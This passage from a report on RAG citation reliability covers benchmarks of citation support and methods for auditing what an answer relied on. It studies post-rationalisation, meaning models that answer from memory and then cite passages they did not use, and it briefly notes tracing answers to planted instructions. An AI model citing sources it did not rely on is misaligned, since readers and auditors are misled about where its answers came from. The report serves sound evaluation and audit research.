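| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always lead to a relevant page, but the page supports the sentence that cites it less than half the time. Checking that a link works therefore gives almost no information about whether the page supports the sentence.

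Two choices in the scoring probably lower the last column. When several sentences came before a citation, the program applied the citation to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. The judge also assessed each citation separately. If a sentence has two claims and cites one source for each, both citations fail here, whereas ALCE would judge them together and pass both. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. (They describe a set of 130 questions, but their published success rates fit about 30 per model.)

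HalluHard gives some support for the ranking, because on its research questions Opus 4.5 was also much less likely than GPT-5.2-thinking to cite a source that didn't support the claim.

More searching made support worse. Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|
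| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with many sources may confuse which fact came from which. That is plausible, but an agent with more material may also combine several sources in one sentence, which this scoring penalises. The published results also don't give the number of citations at each level, and a report based on two tool calls may contain very few, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

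### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A model can also give a correct answer but cite the wrong part of a document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages. The models received page images and had to mark the evidence for each answer with a box.

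The researchers hid one element at a time, such as a paragraph or table, and labelled it crucial if a strong model could no longer answer correctly without it. Their strict score counts an answer only if a judge rated its correctness at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence passed. The evidence passed if the boxes matched at least 60% of the crucial elements or if the judge rated its relevance at least 4 out of 5.

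| Model | Answer score | Strict score (answer and evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The three models with the best answers have almost the same score in the first column but are nearly 60 points apart in the second. The gap between the columns isn't exactly the share of right answers with wrong evidence, because the first column is an average score and the second is a pass rate. But imprecisely drawn boxes explain little of the gap, since they caused only 1–5% of the failures. Boxes on the wrong page or the wrong element caused 35–52%, and in the rest the answer itself was wrong.

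The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the models tested. The researchers used Gemini models to help collect the evidence, which may have favoured Gemini. The task is also harder than citation in a typical RAG system, where the model only has to pick the label of a passage it received. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on this task, but in web research its citations were about as well supported as GPT-5.4's.

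### Remedies before and after writing

One remedy is to have the model first copy the relevant sentences from the source and then write its answer from those quotations. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the source, but a genuine quotation may still not support the sentence written from it.

Gao and colleagues tested a version of this on ALCE. ChatGPT got lower scores on both citation measures when it answered from snippets it had extracted from ten passages than when it answered from five full passages. The snippets were meant to fit more passages into a small prompt, so the result doesn't rule out gains from quotation in newer models that can read whole documents.

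Checking citations after the answer is written has worked better. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and a program kept the one with the highest citation recall. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) revised the citations in finished answers. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations that Llama 3.1 70B had written and had a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, add new ones. The results below use ALCE's measures, but the tests differ, so figures can be compared only within a row.

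| Method | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write from extracted snippets (ChatGPT) | 73.6% | 65.3% | 72.5% | 57.4% |
| Keep the best of four answers (ChatGPT) | 73.6% | 84.8% | 72.5% | 81.6% |
| Revise the citations (Mistral-7B) | 43.7% | 45.3% | 40.9% | 60.7% |
| Have a small model cite (Llama 3.1 70B) | 61.4% | 54.8% | 58.1% | 65.9% |

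Keeping the best of four answers improved both scores by about 10 points. Part of the gain in recall is automatic, because the program chose answers using the same measure later used to score them, but human raters also found the citations better. The answers were no more correct than before, and the method requires generating four times as much text.

Revising the citations mostly raised precision, and the parental-leave example shows why. Deleting citations C and E would raise precision from 3/5 to 3/3, but recall would stay at 3/4 because the last sentence would still lack full support. To raise recall, a system has to find a source for the unsupported part, rewrite the sentence or remove it. The small citing model gained about as much precision as it lost in recall, so it did not improve overall, but it matched a model almost nine times its size.

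Adding citations to an answer written from memory works badly. When ChatGPT answered without retrieved passages and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, citation recall and precision were both 26.7%. The answers still covered 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for answers written from passages.

The evidence for automatic checks is strongest for references that lead to the wrong paper. Shin and colleagues tested a language-model checker on 270 medical references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 with problems and, judging by its reported false-alarm rate, wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. Judging whether a paper supports a particular sentence is harder, as the FACTS judges' frequent disagreements with human raters show.

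A system can also check its answer claim by claim and correct whatever fails. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that this helped smaller models more than larger ones. It also cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations substantially more when each claim linked to a guideline. This trust makes accurate checking more important, because a doctor who trusts the links may be less likely to open them.

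## Auditability: whether an answer can be traced to what produced it

A cited page can support a sentence even if the model never used it. That may not matter to a reader who only wants to check the fact, but it matters to anyone who has to find out why a system gave a particular answer. An answer is auditable if a third party, such as a court, a regulator or a firm's compliance officer, can establish what the system read, what it relied on, and whether the same inputs would produce the same answer again.

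Suppose a firm's AI assistant told an employee she could take 12 weeks of parental leave, when the current policy gave her 16. If the figure came from last year's policy, the firm should mark that document as outdated or replace it, but doing so would not help if the figure came from the model's memory.

### What follows from a readable store

Lewis and colleagues stored knowledge as raw text, unlike earlier memories made of learned numbers. People could read the text, which they saw as a form of interpretability, and edit it to update the system. An auditor can read the store to see what the system could have used, and check a log of its searches to see what the generator received, but neither shows what the generator relied on. In the Hemingway example, BART could complete the book titles from what it had learned in training, without the passages that contained them.

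An auditor can test how a passage in the retrieval store affects an answer by changing the passage, asking the question again and comparing the answers. This is far harder to do with a fact in a model's weights. But an operator can also edit the store after a disputed answer, so the auditor needs a copy of the text as it was when the system gave that answer.

### The same answer with the same citation

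Suppose two models answer that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and both cite the same passage that says so. One model took the answer from the passage, while the other produced it from its training and then searched for a passage that supported it. Both pass a check of citation support because their answers and cited passages are identical.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model received the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage causally influenced the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that supports the answer but did not influence it. They argue that a model answering from memory should say so or leave out the citation.

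Some ways of improving citations conflict with the standard that an answer be traceable to what produced it. A program that attaches sources to a finished answer can improve how well the citations support it, but the sources it chooses don't show how the model arrived at the answer. A model that cites as it writes may cite the sources it actually used, but this isn't guaranteed.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained specifically for RAG, for post-rationalisation. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They then ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase.

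The model repeated the original phrase in 63–70% of the new runs. In those runs, it cited the passage ending with that phrase 12% of the time if the passage had been chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A bare phrase gives no evidence for a claim, so the model seems to choose many of its citations by matching words.

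Wallat and colleagues measured how often the model cited passages to which they had attached stray phrases. Ordinary passages don't have such phrases, so the experiment can't show that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, as they conclude. The original source was also still available in these runs, so the model could have read the fact there and just added a second, bad citation. An auditor has to change the source itself to find out whether an answer depended on it.

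### Changing the evidence and asking again

The simplest test is to remove the cited passage and ask again. Another is to change the fact in the passage. The two tests can give different results, as in this example about a shipbuilding company founded in 1918:

| Model | Original passage | Passage removed | Passage changed to 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the date | 1918 | Abstains or guesses | 1921 |
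| Knows the date and ignores the passage | 1918 | 1918 | 1918 |
| Knows the date but defers to the passage | 1918 | 1918 | 1921 |

Removing the passage identifies the model that needed it, and changing the date in the passage identifies the model that ignores it. The third model doesn't need the passage but follows it when given it. Neither test shows whether that model's original "1918" came from memory or from the passage, because either was enough to produce it.

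In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used the second test to estimate how often models answer from memory even when given passages. They asked 800 questions, each with five passages. Where a value such as a date appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. They counted the answer as based on the passages if the model then gave the false value, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original. They left out most cases where the model gave both values or neither.

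| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a source about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The presence of a citation therefore gives almost no information about where the answer came from. Each answer from memory in the table also contradicts the passage it cites, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage.

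The rates in the second column depend on how implausible the false date was. Abbas and colleagues normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When they moved them by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the Qwen model with 7 billion weights and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the one with 14 billion. With changes of 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model may use a passage when its date is plausible and answer from memory when it is not, so the smallest changes probably give the best estimate for unaltered passages. The method can also undercount answers from memory, because it treats a model as passage-based if it has memorized the answer but follows the passage.

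In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model's answer gave both the date in the edited passage and the date from its training, and noted that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer is more useful to an auditor than either date alone because it shows which date came from the passage and which came from the model.

Abbas and colleagues also ran a standard automatic support check on the answers, and it separated memory answers from passage-based ones no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory chooses a source that agrees with it. That explanation works for ordinary use, where even a perfect support check would pass both models in the Berlin example. But in their experiment the cited passages contradicted the memory answers, so a good check should have caught the wrong dates. Here the check failed because the checking network was poor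 at noticing a changed number.

### Scoring every sentence with ContextCite

An auditor often doesn't know which passage to suspect. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that scores every sentence the model received. It works in three steps:

1. Remove a random half or so of the sentences, and repeat this many times with different selections.
2. After each removal, calculate how probable the model's original answer still is. The model doesn't write a new answer.
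3. Fit a formula that predicts this probability from which sentences remain.

The formula is

log[ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and d is the number of sentences. The variable vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and b sets the probability when every sentence is removed. The left side is the log-odds of p, which can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1.

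Suppose b = −2, two sentences score 3 and 2, and all the others score zero. The answer has a probability of about 95% with both sentences, 50% without the first, 73% without the second and 12% without either.

In one of the paper's examples, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences. A small number is enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences, and the fitting method favours solutions in which most scores are zero. The number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including the network's attention weights and the similarity between each sentence and the answer. It takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but a user can choose to run it only on answers that need investigating.

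ContextCite tries to identify the sources that caused an answer, so it can find sources that a support check would miss. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the passages supports its answer, but removing the misread sentence should still make that answer less likely. The method can also trace an answer to planted instructions. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

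Its scores can be misread, however. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a passage, but the age may get no source, because the method keeps the first sentence in place while it scores the second, and the model can work out the age from that sentence. Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. A passage may also score low only because the model could have stated the fact without it.

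### Comparing whole probability distributions

ContextCite follows the probability of one particular answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, instead measure how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens change. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and compares the probabilities at each token of the original answer. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

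JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the next-token probabilities with and without the sentence, M is their average, and KL is the standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 bits if removing the sentence doesn't change the probabilities, and it is never more than 1 bit. A sentence's score is the sum of these results over all tokens in the answer.

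One of the paper's examples is the answer "A mosquito has two wings." Suppose that with the relevant sentence, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "four" 0.1, and that without it, the model gives "two" 0.2 and "four" 0.8. The divergence at that token is about 0.40 bits. At "has" it would probably be close to zero, since the model would give that word a high probability either way. In the paper's own calculation, "two" also contributed most.

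On Musique, ARC-JSD identified the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods. However, it can take more computation because it needs one run per sentence. The Musique examples average about 94 sentences, so ContextCite with 32 removals needs fewer runs.

"The right sentence" here means the one that human annotators marked as evidence. This is a questionable standard for a method meant to find what the model used. If a model answered from memory, the marked sentence would still support the answer, and a method that pointed to it would be scored as correct even though the answer did not come from that sentence.

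Abbas and colleagues used their edited dates for a more direct test, comparing ten methods by how often each ranked a memory answer as more suspicious than a passage-based one. Guessing would score 50%. Removing passages one at a time scored between 54% and 67%, depending on the model. The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value itself with and without all the passages, and scored 79% on average. The researchers consider even this too inaccurate to act on, because memory answers are rare. If 8 of 100 answers came from memory, a detector that caught 6 of them and wrongly flagged a quarter of the others would flag 29 answers, 23 of them wrongly. The researchers also point out that their best signal measures what a model knew rather than what it used.

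Most of these methods need token probabilities that commercial providers may not reveal. An outside auditor can instead have a different model score the answer. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tested this with six scoring models, none of which had written the answers. A sentence was suspicious if it was about as probable without the passages as with them. On RAGTruth, this method rated an unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a supported one 72–75% of the time. It worked worst on short factual questions, where the scoring model could answer from memory. A second model can help find unsupported sentences, but it can't establish what the model that wrote the answer relied on.

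### When two passages state the same fact

Removal tests can fail when passages repeat each other. Suppose passages A and B both give the date of a merger, which the model can't reliably produce without them. The correct answer has a probability of 0.95 with either passage or both, and 0.10 with neither. Removing only A or only B leaves the probability at 0.95, so the test detects no effect from either passage, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

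| Passages available | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

If passages A and B contain the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies that fact. A method that removes one passage at a time would therefore give both a score of zero, although the answer depends entirely on the fact they share. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that no evidence passage was used when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. They say such low scores occur when the model answers from memory or the passages are irrelevant, but duplicate passages would also produce them.

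ContextCite avoids a score of zero here because its random removals sometimes take out both passages. Removing A matters only when B is also missing, which happens half the time, so each passage gets half of the full effect. With m copies of a fact, each gets 1/2^(m−1) of the full effect, or a sixteenth with five copies. Scores that small may become zero, since the fitting method pushes weak scores to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information.

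Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long PDFs for copies of facts that a benchmark had marked in only one place. They found an exact copy elsewhere for 19.5% of questions in their main sample. Among all the questions they examined, the share for financial reports was 54%. One question is about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The marked source is a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

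They then gave four models six pages that always included a copy, and covered either the marked location or every copy they had found. The table shows how many previously correct answers remained correct.

| Model | Marked location covered | All known copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% |

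For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering one location made no difference, but covering all of them made the answer wrong. An auditor who covered only the marked location would have concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but the difference is large for all four models. Some answers that stayed correct in both tests may still have come from the page, because a few values remained visible in a figure or logo.

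The obvious remedy is to remove all copies together. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) describes a system that groups similar passages, removes one group at a time and measures how much the answer changes. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The rescaling is a drawback for audits because some group always receives credit, even if the model answered from memory and no removal changed the answer.

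Finding every copy is also difficult. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that used a model to check whether each candidate stated the same fact. Covering the copies it found closed 78% of the gap to covering all the annotated copies, but the detector found only about half of the pages with copies. Even small oversights can distort the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of their passages but not in the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory.

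Removing both passages shows that the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model used. An auditor could give each copy a different false date, such as 1921 in A and 1923 in B, and see which one the model repeats. This would show which passage the model follows when the two disagree, which may not be the one it used when they agreed. The distinction often doesn't matter, because a reader can check the answer against either passage. It does matter if only one passage is confidential, or if a publisher is owed payment each time a system uses its article.

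### The records an audit needs

All these tests assume that the auditor has the original inputs. A list of links under the answer isn't enough, because it omits pages that the model read without citing. The operator has to save the following when the system answers:

| Record | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| User's question and earlier conversation | Whether the user introduced the error |
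| Every search query, with its time | Whether the system looked for the right thing |
| Ranked results of each search | Whether the retriever found the right document |
| Exact text given to the model, in order | Whether the model received the relevant part |
| Version of the index and each document | Whether the text has changed since |
| Full prompt, including the operator's instructions | Whether the model was following an order to trust the documents |
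| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Answer, with its citations | Whether someone edited it afterwards |

In the parental-leave case, these records could show that the search returned both policies but the prompt contained only the old one. The fault would then lie in the step that chose which passages to put in the prompt. If the prompt contained both, the auditor would instead investigate why the model followed the old one.

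For search agents, the third and fourth records can differ greatly, because a search may return documents that never reach the model, as Hsu and colleagues found. When an agent writes from another agent's summary, the auditor also needs a record linking the summary to its sources. Without it, the auditor could see the summary but not which pages it was based on.

An auditor can run a removal test on an agent in two ways. The auditor can delete a page from the saved inputs and have the model write the final answer again, which tests whether that step depended on the page. The auditor can also block the page and repeat the whole search, which tests whether the agent would have found the answer elsewhere. In the second test, the agent might find another copy of the page and give the same answer, even though its original answer depended completely on the blocked page.

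The records should report the result of each check separately, because a single overall score would not show which check had failed. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores whether an answer is correct, whether its citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

Complete logs contain users' questions, which may reveal an illness or a legal dispute, and copies of documents that the operator may have no right to keep. A third party also has to trust that the operator hasn't altered the logs. To make changes detectable, the operator can compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and give it to an outsider when the record is created. If the operator later changed the record, the record would no longer match the fingerprint. The outsider would never see the record's contents.

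### Why running the system again may fail

A model may give different answers to the same input, because programs often choose tokens partly at random and providers don't always let users switch this off. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol changed between right and wrong on 3% of their control questions when they repeated identical inputs. Such changes can cause false alarms in removal tests. If an auditor removes 20 passages one at a time, and each run has an independent 3% chance of a random change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.456). The auditor therefore has to repeat each run, with and without the passage, and compare how often the answer changes.

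Live web search makes replay even harder. Authors edit pages, publishers delete them, and search engines change their rankings or adapt them to the user's location. If an auditor searches a month later and gets a different answer, any of these could be the reason. BrowseComp-Plus avoids the problem by using a fixed document store. An operator can get much of the same benefit by saving the text each search returns, so an auditor can replay the answer without searching again.

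Some search products hide these details, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low with Anthropic's official tool. A provider may also link to an address on its own server that redirects to the source. The reader can't tell from such a link which page it leads to, and the link may stop working later. HalluHard's judge couldn't open Gemini's links. Giving a permanent address, the page's title and the date of access would fix much of this, but only a saved copy preserves the text if the page is later edited.

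When a provider retires a model, outsiders can still read the logs of its old answers but can no longer test what would have changed them. Operators who run open-weight models can avoid this by keeping the weights.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

If removing all the relevant passages leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably knew it from training. An auditor might then want to know which training documents it learned the fact from. In principle, the auditor could test this the same way, by removing a document, training the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Kandpal and colleagues did this, but it requires training a second model, whereas removing a retrieved passage only requires running the same model once more. Retrieval's main advantage for auditing is that testing a passage's influence takes little compute.

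Researchers have also applied the approach behind ContextCite to training data. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain, datamodels fit a formula that predicts how a model's output would change if particular training examples were missing. The calculations are almost the same, but each data point used to fit the formula requires training a model on a different selection of examples, which would be far too expensive for today's largest models.

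OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes a less compute-intensive approach. It searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for long word-for-word matches with an answer and shows the documents that contain them. Like a retrieval system, it uses an index built in advance, which lets it search trillions of tokens within seconds.

A match shows that the model's training text contained the words, but not that the matching document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear on thousands of pages, which is the problem of duplicate passages on a much larger scale. A model can also learn a fact from one wording and state it in another, and then a search for exact matches finds nothing. The tool works only if the developer has published the training text, which most leading companies don't do. For their models, an outsider can often show that an answer didn't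 depend on the retrieved passages, but can't show where the model learned it.

### Whether readers check

Audits usually happen after something has gone wrong. In ordinary use, only the reader is in a position to check an answer. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results help people spot errors. Each of the 560 US adults in the study saw nine questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were accurate, three contained a minor error and three a major one. For example, the accurate answer to a question about swallowed chewing gum was that it normally passes through the body. The version with a minor error added that it often blocks the intestines, and the one with a major error claimed that it wraps itself around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

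One group saw only the answers. A second also saw fixed screenshots of the top three Google results. A third had to run a search themselves, using a suggested query that they could change. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Group | Accurate answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
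| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people more sceptical of false answers, with no significant difference between them. Only people who searched for themselves also rated accurate answers higher. The quality of the results doesn't explain this difference, since about 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust a system that supplies evidence for its own claims.

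The improvement was modest. Even with search results, people rated answers with minor errors at about 3.4, on the "accurate" side of the scale. Readers are also most likely to meet minor errors in practice, since few current systems would make an error as obvious as claiming that chewing gum causes laughter. The conditions were favourable too, because the experiment showed people the evidence or required them to look for it. Nahar and colleagues cite other research in which searching online made people more likely to believe misinformation.

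The search results were also independent of the answers, unlike the citations in a RAG system. A reader who follows a citation to an outdated policy will find the same error there, but has a better chance of finding the current version through a separate search.

Showing the evidence may also be unattractive to developers. Participants who saw search results rated the language model lower, at 3.34 and 3.33 out of 5 in the two groups, compared with 3.55 without them. They had learned that some of its answers were wrong. People using an assistant for their own purposes might be more grateful for the chance to check its answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

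Citations can increase trust even when nobody reads them. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, although people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citations.

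Outside experiments, people seldom open the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Many of those searches were presumably too trivial to need checking, so the figure for medical or legal questions could be higher. Even so, an operator can't rely on user complaints to learn how often its citations fail, but it can have staff check a random sample of answers. If they find no failures in 300 answers, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, provided that the checkers can recognise a failure.
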